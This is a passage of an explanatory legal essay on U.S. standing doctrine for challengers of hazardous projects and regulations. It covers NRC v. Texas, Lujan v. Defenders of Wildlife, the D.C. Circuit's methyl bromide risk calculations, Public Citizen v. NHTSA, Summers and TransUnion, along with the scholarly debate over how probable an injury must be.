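Besides showing standing, she must submit a "contention", a specific objection with enough information to show a genuine dispute about a material fact or point of law. A supported claim that the application understates the local flood risk might succeed, but simply saying that the reactor frightens her would fail. At present she files the two together. In March 2026 the NRC proposed changes to speed up its hearings, which would have people in some proceedings file them separately, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Exchange Monitor (2026)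 reported that when the NRC rescheduled a different kind of hearing in June 2026, it said its process for formal challenges to licenses was unchanged.

### NRC v. Texas (2025): injured, but not a party

A challenger who fails to become a party in the NRC's licensing proceeding can lose the right to contest the license in court, no matter how serious her injury. The challengers in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) lost that right for this reason.

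In 2021 the NRC gave Interim Storage Partners a 40-year license to store used nuclear fuel in Andrews County, in West Texas. The company planned to hold at least 5,000 metric tons, and possibly up to 40,000, in the middle of the country's most productive oil region. A Texas state agency objected in comments on the NRC's draft environmental study. So did Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the area. Fasken also asked to join the proceeding as a party, but the NRC refused because it found Fasken had not raised an acceptable contention. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal.

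Texas and Fasken then challenged the license itself in a different appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, arguing that federal law did not allow private storage away from a reactor. They won there in 2023, but the Supreme Court reversed six to three. Under the Hobbs Act of 1950, only a "party aggrieved" by an NRC licensing order may ask a court to review it. The Administrative Procedure Act uses the wider phrase "person aggrieved". Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, held that a party to an NRC licensing case is either the applicant or someone the agency has admitted to the case. Submitting comments does not make someone a party, much as filing a brief in someone else's lawsuit does not.

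Texas and Fasken also argued that courts could step in because the NRC had acted entirely outside its powers. Kavanaugh answered that this exception is very narrow and does not apply when the law already provides an adequate route to court. The majority did not decide whether the license was lawful. The Fifth Circuit (2025) then dismissed the petition.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, thought it obvious that radioactive waste put both the state and a neighboring landowner at risk. He would have treated both as parties because they had taken an active part in the environmental review. He also objected that the ruling lets an agency's restrictive rules, which may be unlawful, determine who can challenge its decisions.

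Kavanaugh replied that anyone the NRC turns away can appeal the refusal. Fasken had appealed and lost, but had not argued that the rules were unlawful, and Texas had never asked to join. This is a good answer to Texas, but it is less reassuring for a neighbor with a real injury who cannot frame her objection as the NRC requires, because she can ask a court only whether the agency should have let her in.

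## Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992): the three-part test and the limits on Congress

Texas and Fasken lost the nuclear waste case because Congress had allowed only parties to the agency's proceeding to sue. The Endangered Species Act, by contrast, let "any person" sue over a violation, but the Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that a plaintiff still needed an injury of her own. Adler (2024) credits the decision with defining the law of standing for over thirty years. It is also the main obstacle for anyone who wants a court to make the government regulate someone else more strictly.

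### The crocodile and the elephant

The Endangered Species Act requires every federal agency to consult the Secretary of the Interior (or, for marine species, the Secretary of Commerce) to make sure nothing it does or pays for is likely to jeopardize an endangered species. In 1978 the government said this duty covered projects abroad. It began to reconsider the next year, and in 1986 it adopted a new rule limiting the duty to the United States and the high seas.

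The conservation group Defenders of Wildlife and other organizations sued the Secretary of the Interior to restore the old rule. They won in the lower courts, and the trial judge ordered the Secretary to publish a revised rule. To keep that victory in the Supreme Court, they had to show that at least one of their members had standing, and they relied on sworn statements from two members.

Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt in 1986. She said that American officials' help in overhauling the Aswan High Dam would harm her because she intended to go back and hoped to see the crocodile itself. Amy Skilbred had visited Sri Lanka in 1981, at what later became the site of the Mahaweli development project. The Agency for International Development (AID), which distributes American foreign aid, was paying for part of the project. Skilbred had not seen any elephants or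 leopards and hoped to see some on her next trip. When the government's lawyers asked when that would be, she said she did not know, since Sri Lanka was in a civil war, and added, "Not next year, I will say."

The Court had recently shown how closely it would read such statements. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), the Court held that an environmental group lacked standing to challenge the government's decision to lift protective restrictions on 180 million acres of public land, an area larger than Texas. A plaintiff had to use the land that the decision affected, and using land "in the vicinity" was not enough.

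### Why a plan to return "some day" was not enough

Justice Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court, and five other justices agreed with him that Kelly and Skilbred had shown no injury. He described injury, causation and redressability as the "irreducible constitutional minimum" of standing. He accepted that courts can protect a person's interest in seeing an animal, even if the reason is purely aesthetic. He also assumed, with some doubt, that the projects threatened the species. But he found nothing to show that the loss of the animals would soon affect the two women. Their earlier trips did not prove that it would, and "some day" intentions to return, without concrete plans or even a date, did not make an injury imminent.

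In a footnote, Scalia called imminence "a somewhat elastic concept" whose purpose is to keep out speculative injuries. He wanted a high degree of immediacy in this case because the women had given no date and because the injury depended partly on their own choices. Otherwise, the Court might decide a case in which nobody would have been hurt.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Justice David Souter, admitted that asking the two women for airline tickets or a return date "may seem trivial". But neither used the sites regularly or claimed to have been back since the projects began.

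Justice Blackmun, joined in dissent by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, called the demand for a travel plan an empty formality. He argued that a reasonable judge could have concluded that the two Defenders members would go again, since both worked in wildlife preservation and had made the trip before. He feared that a nurse denied a hospital job because of her race would now have to prove that she had arranged daycare for her child. Scalia answered that the nurse had already been harmed and that only the extent of the harm remained to be settled.

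Unlike the majority, Justice John Paul Stevens would have measured imminence by the timing and likelihood of the environmental damage. In his view, someone who studies a species is injured when the animals die, whatever the date of her next visit. He compared this to a death in the family, which hurts the relatives at once even if they have no reunion planned. His approach seems more natural for a danger that may arrive at any time.

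As in *Sierra Club*, a plaintiff with some money and good advice could have met the requirement. A plane ticket to Sri Lanka for a specific date might well have satisfied Kennedy and Souter, and without them Scalia had only four votes.

The groups also offered theories of injury that did not depend on travel:

- under the "ecosystem nexus", anyone who used any part of a connected ecosystem could sue over damage elsewhere in it;
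- under the "animal nexus", anyone with an interest in seeing or studying the species could sue, wherever she lived;
- under the "vocational nexus", anyone who worked with the species could sue.

Scalia rejected all of them. He wrote that the groups' reasoning would let a keeper of Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo sue because AID had failed to consult about a project in Sri Lanka, which he called "beyond all reason". He thought that a person who works with a particular threatened animal clearly faces harm, and that someone who works with the species in the region where the threat arises might just qualify. He dismissed claims of harm based on any weaker connection as "pure speculation and fantasy".

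Blackmun saw no reason for distance to matter so much, since a keeper loses his livelihood if his future supply of elephants disappears. Kennedy agreed that the plaintiffs' theories failed on this evidence but would not rule out a similar theory in another case. A plaintiff who can trace a distant event to her own work or home therefore still has an argument for standing, though she needs facts to support every step of that link.

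### Would a court order have helped?

Scalia also thought that winning would not have helped the plaintiffs, but only three justices joined this part of his opinion. Kennedy and Souter did not decide the question, so this part was not a holding of the Court.

The groups had sued the Secretary over a general rule instead of suing AID over the Mahaweli project. A judge could order the Secretary to rewrite his rule, but the funding agencies were not parties, and AID had long insisted that it had to consult only about domestic projects. AID had also supplied less than 10% of the money for Mahaweli, and Scalia found no evidence that the project would stop, or do less harm to wildlife, without that share.

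Blackmun replied that AID's share came to $170 million, while Sri Lanka's gross national product was less than $6 billion. He added that Sri Lanka had asked AID for help in reducing the harm to wildlife, so AID presumably had some influence, and that the groups were asking for consultation, not for AID to withdraw its money. Stevens added that federal agencies would surely obey the Supreme Court's reading of the Act. Scalia conceded that they probably would, but said that redressability depends on the facts when a suit begins, and nobody could have known then that this one would reach the Court.

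Blackmun seems right about the money, because a donor can influence a project without paying for most of it. The groups were partly responsible for the other problem, which a plaintiff can avoid by suing the body that can stop the harm. But she may then have to sue separately over every project.

### Why regulated companies find it easier to sue

Suppose an agency orders a factory to install a filter. The owner would have little trouble establishing standing to sue, because the order costs him money and a judge can cancel it. If the agency decides not to require a filter, a neighbor who breathes the smoke would have a harder time, because she has to show that the smoke harms her and that the factory would pollute less if the agency acted.

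Scalia turned this difference into a general principle. When the plaintiff is the object of the government's action, he wrote, there is "ordinarily little question" that she has standing. When she complains that the government has unlawfully regulated someone else, or failed to, "much more is needed". He reasoned that causation and redressability in such cases usually depend on how the regulated person, and perhaps others, would respond, so the plaintiff has to produce facts showing that they would respond in a way that helps her.

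*What's Standing After Lujan?* (Sunstein, 1992) describes several earlier cases that plaintiffs lost because of the same difficulty. In 1973 a mother wanted a Texas prosecutor to charge her child's father with failing to pay support. The Court said that he might just go to jail, which would leave her no better off. In 1976 poor patients challenged a tax ruling that let hospitals provide less free care, and lost because the hospitals might have turned them away anyway. In 1984 the parents of black schoolchildren challenged tax benefits for segregated private schools, and lost because they could not show that ending the benefits would change anything for their own children. The laws these plaintiffs relied on were meant to help them.

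Sunstein objects that an agency can break the law by regulating too little as well as too much. Much research in the 1960s and 1970s suggested that organized industries could put steadier pressure on agencies than the scattered public could. Sunstein warns against exaggerating this finding, but thinks it makes a rule that favors industry's access to the courts look perverse. He also doubts that the line between the two groups is natural. A factory owner who wants to be left alone also relies on legal rights, such as those property law gives him.

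Scalia's point about causation is sound where third parties are unpredictable, but it is no reason to be wary of a plaintiff whose causal chain is short, such as a worker in a plant where the agency has waived a safety rule. He said that standing is harder to establish but still possible in cases that depend on a third party's conduct.

Even so, the difference probably affects what agencies do, because a strict rule will almost certainly draw a lawsuit and a weak one may not. If a regulator ordered a company to delay a dangerous product, the company could challenge the order immediately. Someone who thought the delay was too short would have to show how a longer one would protect her.

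### Footnote 7: the neighbor of the dam

The most useful passage in *Lujan* for opponents of a hazardous project is footnote 7, where Scalia wrote that a person with a procedural right that protects her concrete interests can enforce it without meeting "all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy".

His example was someone who lives next to the site of a proposed dam that needs a federal license. If the agency has failed to prepare the environmental study that the law requires, the neighbor has standing, even though she cannot show that a study would lead the agency to refuse or change the license, and even though the dam will not be finished for many years. People at the other end of the country do not have standing, because the dam threatens nothing of theirs.

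Without this exception, hardly anyone could enforce a duty to study or consult. A study is meant to find out what officials do not yet know, so a plaintiff can rarely prove in advance how it would affect their decision. The neighbors in *Duke Power* had to show that the nuclear plants would probably not be finished without the liability cap, but the neighbor of the dam has no such burden because she is asking for an order to do the study.

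Consultation is a procedure, and Scalia said that because of footnote 7 he was not relying on the government's argument that agencies might consult the Secretary and then ignore his advice. But the footnote still requires a plaintiff to have a threatened interest of her own, and Kelly and Skilbred failed to show one. The difference between them and the neighbor in the footnote seems to be that she already lives beside the site and only the dam is in the future, whereas their own connection with the sites was also in the future.

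Blackmun, in dissent, wanted a more generous rule. He wrote that Congress could have forbidden agencies to destroy more than, say, 5% of a species, but that it often prefers to give officials some freedom and make them follow a procedure. Under the Act, the Secretary must give the agency a written opinion and suggest reasonable alternatives. Meanwhile, the agency may not commit resources in ways that rule out those alternatives. Blackmun thought some procedures are so closely tied to preventing harm that a breach can itself show a sufficient likelihood of injury. Scalia replied that the dissent could not name one case in which the Court had found standing based on a procedural right alone.

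Footnote 7 suits disputes over technological risk well, because opponents of a technology often want a proper assessment but can seldom say what it would find. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Court was similarly lenient on redressability when a state sued over climate change. But a plaintiff can use the footnote only if the law requires a procedure, so it doesn't help her against a private company that needs no permit and has no duty to study its product.

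### Can Congress let everyone sue?

The appeals court had found standing on a simpler ground. It reasoned that the Act, by letting any person sue over any violation, gave everyone a right to have agencies consult, so an agency that failed to consult injured everyone. According to Sunstein, nearly every major federal environmental statute had a citizen-suit provision of this kind.

Scalia called the appeals court's conclusion "remarkable". He distinguished the case from three kinds of lawsuit he did not object to. The dam's neighbor has a concrete interest of her own. Each victim of a mass fraud has lost something, however many victims there are. A private person who sues a wrongdoer for the government's benefit has a stake in the result when Congress offers a cash bounty for winning. The plaintiffs in this case claimed only a right to have the executive branch follow the law.

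The Court had refused to hear complaints like that since at least 1922, when it dismissed a citizen's challenge to the states' ratification of the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote. In 1937 it turned away a man who said that Justice Hugo Black's appointment was unconstitutional, and in 1974 a taxpayer who wanted the Central Intelligence Agency's spending made public. Congress had not authorized any of those suits, but Scalia said this made no difference. Article II of the Constitution tells the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed," and he thought that if Congress could turn the public's interest in lawful government into a right belonging to each citizen, it could transfer this duty to the courts.

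Blackmun thought the Court had misidentified which branch was losing power. Congress had written the consultation requirement and asked the courts to enforce it. If the courts could not, the President's officials would gain power at the expense of Congress.

The citizen-suit provisions remain in force, but a plaintiff who uses one must also have an injury. Scalia agreed that Congress can give legal protection to real harms that the law previously ignored, and cited a person's interest in living in a racially integrated community. Kennedy went further, writing that Congress may "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" that create a case where none existed before. He added that Congress must at least identify the injury and connect it to the people who may sue. The Act had done neither, because it let anyone sue over any violation without specifying how a violation hurts anyone.

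Since the majority needed Kennedy's and Souter's votes, Kennedy's concurrence is the natural starting point for drafting any new right to sue, including one over AI. But careful drafting may not be enough, as the failed suits over credit card receipts suggest. Scalia had said only that the injury requirement must remain "in suits against the Government, at least", but *TransUnion* later applied it to a suit against a private credit-reporting company.

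As in *SCRAP*, sharing an injury with many people does not rule out standing. Kennedy asked only that the plaintiff be injured "in a concrete and personal way". For example, a leak that poisons a city's water injures every resident who drinks it.

### Scalia, Sunstein and the history of the test

Scalia had worked out much of this argument before he joined the Supreme Court. In *The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element of the Separation of Powers* (1983), written when he was an appeals judge, he asked the question that Kavanaugh later quoted in the mifepristone case: "What's it to you?" He rejected the usual explanation for requiring a personal stake, which is that it makes for better argument in court. He pointed out that national organizations such as the American Civil Liberties Union often argue best, though they may have no injury at all.

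Scalia thought standing limits judges to protecting individuals and minorities from the majority. A person whom the government orders to do something may need that protection. In his view, a person who complains that the government has not regulated somebody else has usually lost only what every citizen has lost, and can try to persuade the voters. He thought judges poorly suited to deciding what is good for the public, because they come from a highly educated class and never face an election. Strict enforcement of environmental law, he wrote, had been more popular in the classrooms of Cambridge and New Haven than in the factories of Detroit.

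One of Scalia's targets was a 1971 decision that had held up the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland. He complained that the opinion did not make clear whether the plaintiffs were environmentalists, neighbors or rival coal companies. The judges had said that courts must see that important laws do not get lost in the federal bureaucracy. Scalia thought it was good that some laws did. Officials had largely stopped enforcing Sunday closing laws, for example, long before legislatures repealed them.

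The article also went further than *Lujan*, suggesting that some concrete injuries might be too widely shared to support standing even if Congress wanted to allow the suit. Scalia's example was a government action affecting "all who breathe". He expected ordinary politics to deal fairly with a problem that affected so many people. If the Court had adopted this view, federal courts could not have heard suits over the dangers that threaten the most people.

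Scalia's argument is weakest when Congress has authorized citizen suits, because a legislative majority has then used the political process to enlist the courts' help. That is presumably why the opinion in *Lujan* put so much weight on the President's duty to execute the laws, which Congress cannot transfer to the courts.

Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, replied within months that the Constitution's history does not support the decision. In eighteenth-century England, a "stranger" with no personal interest could ask a court to stop another court or an official from exceeding its powers. The first American Congresses passed laws that let private people with no injury sue lawbreakers, including those who imported liquor without paying duty or took part in the foreign slave trade, and keep part of the penalty. Sunstein found no evidence that anyone at the time thought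 these suits unconstitutional.

He also counted the cases in which the Supreme Court had discussed standing as a requirement of Article III. There were 117 by July 1992, 109 of them since 1965. No court had used the phrase "injury in fact" before 1970. He admitted that the count is crude evidence, since an old idea can acquire a new name. He thinks a plaintiff has standing if some law gives her a right to sue, and that the Constitution requires nothing more. Sunstein (2022), in *Injury In Fact, Transformed*, traces the phrase to a 1955 article by the law professor Kenneth Culp Davis and says that the Court made up the constitutional test.

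Sunstein's second objection is that nobody can identify an "injury in fact" by looking at facts alone. A fair-housing group may send out testers, people who pretend to want an apartment to find out whether the landlord lies to black applicants. The Supreme Court still let a tester sue in *Havens*, because Congress had given everyone a right to truthful information about housing. Sunstein argues that the statute changed only the law, since the lie was the same before and after it.

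The historical evidence is more mixed than he suggests. Woolhandler and Nelson, in *Does History Defeat Standing Doctrine?* (2004), find that courts in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had an active law of standing. They do not claim that history requires the modern test, and they accept that the early suits for a share of the penalty are evidence against that claim. Law & Liberty's *Article III's Case-or-Controversy Requirement* reports a further difficulty raised by the legal historian James Pfander. Early Congresses had courts hear citizenship applications, which involved no opposing party and no injury to the applicant.

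Sunstein concedes that the early suits differ from modern citizen suits in that they usually targeted private people and the winner received money. He answers that some of the early suits could also be brought against officials, and that the money was an incentive and did not create an injury. So far, he has shown that the framers knew of suits by strangers and tolerated them, but not quite that they would have let Congress authorize any citizen to supervise the executive branch.

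Some of *Lujan*'s defenders therefore rely less on Article III than on the President's powers. *Of Citizen Suits and Citizen Sunstein* agrees with much of Sunstein's case but concludes that Congress cannot give standing to everyone, because the Constitution makes a single executive accountable for enforcing the law. *Against the Article II Theory of Standing* (Setzer 2025) finds growing support for this kind of argument, including in *TransUnion*, but opposes it. If the argument prevailed, it could threaten private enforcement even by some plaintiffs who meet the *Lujan* test.

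Justice Thomas has proposed a different test, based on history. As Smitherman (2024) explains it, a plaintiff enforcing a private right, such as a right to her own property, would not need to show any further injury, but one enforcing a duty owed to the whole public would need to show "special damage", a term from the old law of public nuisance. Smitherman found no agreed meaning for that term in the early English and American sources.

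The Court shows no sign of abandoning the test. Pushaw (2024) criticizes the justices' use of history but notes that all of them accept the three requirements. In 1992, Sunstein advised Congress to work within the decision by offering a cash bounty to citizens who win their suits. Scalia had said he was not ruling out bounties, but his example was a suit against a private party, so a bounty for suing the government would be riskier.

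## The methyl bromide case (2006): how large a risk counts as an injury

Under *Lujan*, a future injury must be imminent, but the Supreme Court did not say how likely it has to be. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, tried to answer that question numerically in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). An environmental group had sued over methyl bromide, a pesticide that thins the ozone layer and so slightly raises everyone's risk of skin cancer. In March the court ruled that the added risk was too small to give the group standing. In August, after looking at the numbers again, it withdrew that opinion and found standing.

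### The pesticide and the stockpile

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil before planting to kill pests. The gas also damages the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation. Greater exposure to that radiation is linked to skin cancer and cataracts. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, came to require developed countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the treaty's members agreed were critical.

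In 2004 the members approved 8,942 metric tons for critical uses in the United States in 2005, of which 7,659 tons could be new supply. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule allowing all of it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) objected that the country already had a stockpile, apparently at least as large as the total approved, and that the members had agreed countries should use their stocks before making more.

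NRDC's expert, Sasha Madronich, estimated that the new supply would cause more than 10 deaths, more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and more than 700 cataracts.

### March 2006: one death in 12,000 years

In its March opinion, the D.C. Circuit took the deaths as its example. Madronich's model covered 145 years, and the country had about 293 million people, so Judge Raymond Randolph divided the deaths by both:

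10 deaths ÷ (293 million people × 145 years) = about 1 in 4.2 billion per person per year

NRDC had 490,274 members. Randolph quoted an expert for the methyl bromide industry, who said that even if none of them died of anything else, the rule would take about 12,000 years to kill one of them.

The calculations in Randolph's footnotes contain two errors. He gave each member 100 years of exposure to the sun but then spread the resulting deaths over 145 years. Using the same period for both gives one death in about 8,700 years, which would hardly have helped NRDC. The more important error is that Randolph gave a person's chance of getting a nonfatal skin cancer over the next 145 years as 1 in 21 million, which is the chance for a single year. Over 145 years it would be 2,000 in 293 million, or about 1 in 146,500.

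He also doubted the estimate. The model assumed that exemptions would continue until 2018, although nothing in the record showed that the EPA planned any after 2006, and some of the predicted victims might live in other countries.

NRDC argued that any increase in risk is an injury, as several other appeals courts had suggested. Randolph answered that a risk that doubles from 1 in 100 billion to 2 in 100 billion is still trivial. He quoted another judge's warning that on NRDC's view anyone could sue NASA for doing too little about meteorites. His court required a "substantial probability" of injury, which had to mean at least a non-trivial one. But he allowed that the severity of a harm might affect the assessment, which could help a plaintiff who fears an unlikely disaster.

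NRDC also said that its members would have to take extra precautions against the sun. Randolph thought that would be irrational at these odds.

### August 2006: two to four cancers

When NRDC asked the court to reconsider, the most useful evidence came from the EPA's expert, Reva Rubenstein, who had built the model both sides relied on. She told the judges that it was "not practical" to express the risk per year and that they should use lifetime risk.

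A person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule was 1 in 200,000 according to the industry and 1 in 129,000 according to the EPA. Among NRDC's members, that comes to:

- 490,274 ÷ 200,000 = about 2.5 cases (industry);
- 490,274 ÷ 129,000 = about 3.8 cases (EPA).

Randolph, writing for the same three judges, inferred that two to four members would develop cancer because of the rule, and held that this was enough for standing.

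Counting per year makes the same danger look much smaller. If a lifetime is 80 years, the EPA's figure becomes about 1 in 10 million per year, or one case among the members every 21 years. But the change of period explains only part of the court's change of mind. Randolph had also switched from deaths to cancers, which Madronich expected to be 200 times as common. Madronich's estimates, with the 100 years of exposure that Randolph allowed in March, show the effect of each change:

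| Harm | Risk per person per year | Risk per person over 100 years | Expected cases among 490,274 members over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from skin cancer | 1 in 4.2 billion | 1 in 42 million | 0.01 |
| Nonfatal skin cancer | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 212,000 | 2.3 |

Measuring risk over a lifetime but still counting only deaths would have given an expected hundredth of a death among NRDC's members. Randolph did not explain why he counted cancers instead, but the change seems right, because a nonfatal cancer is plainly an injury and the Supreme Court had said in *SCRAP* that even a trifle can be enough for standing. The March opinion quoted Madronich's estimate of the number of cancers but calculated each person's risk only in a footnote, which gave the wrong time period.

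### One member's risk or the whole group's?

An organization that sues for its members needs only one who could have sued alone. Each NRDC member faced the same lifetime risk, at most 1 in 129,000, and would have faced it in a club of ten. The chance that the rule would hurt *somebody* in the group, however, depends on the group's size. If each of *n* members independently faces a risk *p*, the chance that at least one of them suffers the harm is:

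1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance that at least one NRDC member would be harmed is about 91% using the industry's risk estimate and 98% using the EPA's. For a group of 1,000 people facing the same risk, the chance is less than 1%.

The August opinion leaves it unclear which of these probabilities gave NRDC standing. Randolph wrote that "this risk is sufficient", apparently meaning the individual risk, and then counted the cases expected among NRDC's members. He also declined to say whether courts should approach standing quantitatively. A sunbather suing alone could therefore cite the decision, but so could an opponent arguing that NRDC had standing because of its large membership.

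In 2008, another appeals court found standing by relying openly on the probability that at least one of a group's members would be harmed (Bradley and Young, 2024, *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*). A civil rights organization in Florida had challenged a voter registration law that allegedly rejected 2% of minority applicants. About 200 of the organization's members were likely to be subject to the law, so the chance that it would reject at least one of them was 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

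### NRDC loses anyway

The D.C. Circuit found that NRDC had standing but rejected its claims. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to act consistently with the Montreal Protocol, but the conditions about stockpiles appeared only in later decisions by the treaty's members. Randolph held that those decisions were not law that an American court could enforce. If they were, Congress might have unconstitutionally given lawmaking power to an international body. He reasoned that if the members of a treaty on saving fuel later agreed to a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think American traffic law had changed. Other countries could hold the United States to its promises by negotiation.

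NRDC also complained that the EPA had not disclosed the size of the stockpile, but the court found that the agency had properly followed its own confidentiality rule. In January 2008 the same court denied a challenge to the exemption for 2007, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2008).

### Public Citizen v. NHTSA: a substantial increase and a substantial risk

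The D.C. Circuit (2007) took a much stricter view the next year, in an opinion by then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh. After a series of deaths from tire blowouts, Congress had required new cars to warn drivers about underinflated tires. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required a warning light to come on within 20 minutes after a tire fell 25% below the recommended pressure. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, thought the law required more. It claimed that the weaker rule would leave several hundred more Americans injured every year.

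Kavanaugh accepted that a car accident is a concrete and particularized injury, even if many people are in one. He quoted Scalia's remark that if two accident victims both have burnt arms, "they are different arms". But he doubted that the injuries were imminent, because nobody could say which of 300 million people would be hurt, or when.

He wrote that he would have rejected the claim if he had only the Supreme Court's precedents to follow. His own court's earlier decisions, including the methyl bromide case, left some room for claims about increased risk, and he read them as requiring both:

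- a substantial increase in the risk of harm;
- a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included.

A plaintiff would lack standing to sue over a chemical that doubles a risk of 1 in 100 billion, because the resulting probability is still tiny, or over one that adds one in a billion to a smoker's already high risk of cancer, because the increase is tiny. Kavanaugh gave no figure for "substantial" but said judges should interpret it very strictly.

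Kavanaugh also refused to add the members' risks together, reasoning that 130,000 remote claims are all still remote. This is hard to reconcile with the August opinion's count of two to four cancers. He also would not treat the increased risk itself as an injury, a possibility Sunstein had discussed in his 1992 article on *Lujan*. He thought that risk alone was abstract and fell on everyone alike, and that if it counted, any harm that might happen someday would become a present injury. Almost every regulation leaves some danger that a stricter one would reduce, so almost anyone could then challenge almost any rule.

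Kavanaugh pointed out that people who are actually hurt may be able to sue the carmaker. That answer is reasonable for car accidents but much weaker for a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay, which was the neighbors' complaint in *Duke Power*.

The court let Public Citizen submit more evidence, and the group's statistician estimated a larger risk than NRDC's. He estimated that a stricter pressure threshold would lower each member's lifetime risk of death by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000, which would prevent about 2 to 11 deaths among 130,000 members. The EPA's estimate for methyl bromide was 0.8 in 100,000, and that was the risk of nonfatal cancer.

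In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because the judges did not trust these numbers. The statistician had included recalled tires, which often fail because of defects rather than low pressure. He had also counted the cars in which the stricter threshold would trigger the warning sooner, but not the 39% in which it would trigger the warning later. To estimate the effect of the 20-minute delay, he had used the length of people's commutes, which ignored other trips taken by people with short commutes.

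The court therefore never decided whether a sound estimate of the same size would have been enough. It suggested that the full court might one day have to reconsider how such claims apply to safety rules. Judge David Sentelle wanted to abandon "probabilistic harm" at once, because he thought congressional committees and agencies should examine this sort of evidence. He had a point about the work involved, since the judges had written two opinions on standing and had still not considered whether the tire rule was lawful.

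### Summers v. Earth Island Institute: name the member

The U.S. Supreme Court addressed the counting of members in a case about logging. The Forest Service had exempted small sales of fire-damaged timber from its procedures for public notice and comment. Environmental groups challenged the exemption and one sale, at Burnt Ridge in California. One of their members, Ara Marderosian, had often visited that site and planned to return soon, and the government conceded that this gave him standing. The parties then settled the Burnt Ridge dispute, but the groups wanted to continue challenging the exemption nationwide.

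In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the plaintiffs had only Jim Bensman to show a threatened injury. He said he had been to many national forests and planned to visit more, without naming them. Justice Scalia wrote for a majority of five that this was not enough. The national forests cover more than 190 million acres, so there was a chance, but "hardly a likelihood", that Bensman would come across land where the challenged exemption applied.

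Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the groups had standing without Bensman. They had hundreds of thousands of members who used the forests, and the Forest Service admitted that it planned thousands more projects under the exemption, so some members were almost certain to be affected. In the extracts from *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* that Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint, Breyer argued that a threat can be realistic even if the plaintiff cannot supply "precise times, dates, and GPS coordinates". He asked whether a court would turn away a landowner whose property was certain to be damaged by a neighbor's dam, just because the damage was several years away.

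Scalia called Breyer's reliance on statistical probability "hitherto unheard-of", although the D.C. Circuit had come close to it in the methyl bromide case. He held that an organization must identify at least one member who has suffered or will suffer harm. He wrote that courts cannot easily check claims about unnamed members, and that an organization should not find it difficult to name one affected member if there are thousands.

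That requirement is fair for hikers, since a group can ask its members where they walk. But nobody can know in advance which two to four people will get skin cancer. If the rule in *Summers* covers such cases, NRDC could no longer rely on the expected number of victims. It would have to name a member and argue that her 1 in 129,000 risk was substantial.

The Supreme Court has not ruled on that argument. The majority in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) required a "certainly impending" injury, and Breyer's dissent cited the methyl bromide decision as an example of standing based on increased risk.

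### TransUnion v. Ramirez: an injunction but not damages

A risk that has not come true may still justify an injunction, but by itself it does not entitle anyone to damages. The Supreme Court made this distinction in 2021 in a case against TransUnion, a credit-reporting company. TransUnion had put alerts in the files of 8,185 people, wrongly saying that their names matched a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Court agreed that those people had a concrete injury. The other 6,332 had the same mistake in their files, but the company had not sent it to anyone during the period covered by the suit. They argued that they had been at risk, but the Court held that this risk alone did not entitle them to damages.

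Kavanaugh, by then on the Supreme Court, wrote for a majority of five that this was not enough for damages. According to the official summary of *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, a person can seek an injunction against a future harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Someone seeking damages for a past risk must show that the harm occurred or that exposure to the risk caused a separate injury. One of his examples, recounted by JD Supra, was a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she gets home unharmed, she has no injury and can't claim damages.

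The distinction would not have hurt NRDC, which wanted the court to set aside a rule rather than award money. But under it, a plaintiff who waits until the danger has passed may have nothing left to sue over. The Court also did not set a numerical threshold for "substantial" risk.

### Should judges set a minimum risk?

Leiter (2009), in *Substance or Illusion*, argues that courts should not require a minimum level of risk for standing. She had worked on NRDC's briefs in the methyl bromide case, and she mocks the March opinion for calculating to seven decimal places. She mainly objects that no moral or legal theory explains why a small risk of death or illness is not an injury. A minimum, she says, can protect harmful policies from review, since a tiny risk to each person may still mean many victims. It also makes citizens pay for expert statistics before a judge will consider their case.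 She thinks Congress is better placed than courts to decide which small risks should count, and that agencies are better at measuring them.

Other scholars disagree about whether large groups should benefit from their size. Bradford Mank prefers Breyer's approach and proposes asking whether there is a "realistic threat" of harm. Heather Elliott warns that if enough large groups joined together, they could challenge almost any failure to enforce the law. The formula above supports her concern, since a coalition of five million people who each faced a one-in-a-million risk would have a more than 99% chance of including a victim.

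Bradley and Young think the search for the right probability is a mistake, because Article III does not set one and the answer depends on how a court describes the injury. If a company carelessly leaks a customer's personal data, for example, a court could describe the injury as identity theft, which may never happen, or as exposure to the risk of theft, which has already happened. They would have judges look to the law the plaintiff is suing under to see which harms it protects against, within the limits set by *Lujan* and *TransUnion*.

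They would largely abolish imminence as a separate requirement of standing and rely mostly on other rules instead. A plaintiff who wants an injunction already has to show that harm is likely enough to justify one, and the ripeness doctrine already screens out suits brought too early. They also distinguish uncertainty about whether a policy will affect the plaintiff at all from uncertainty about whether it will hurt her once it does. Bensman might never have seen an affected forest, whereas everyone in the methyl bromide case lived under the same ozone layer.

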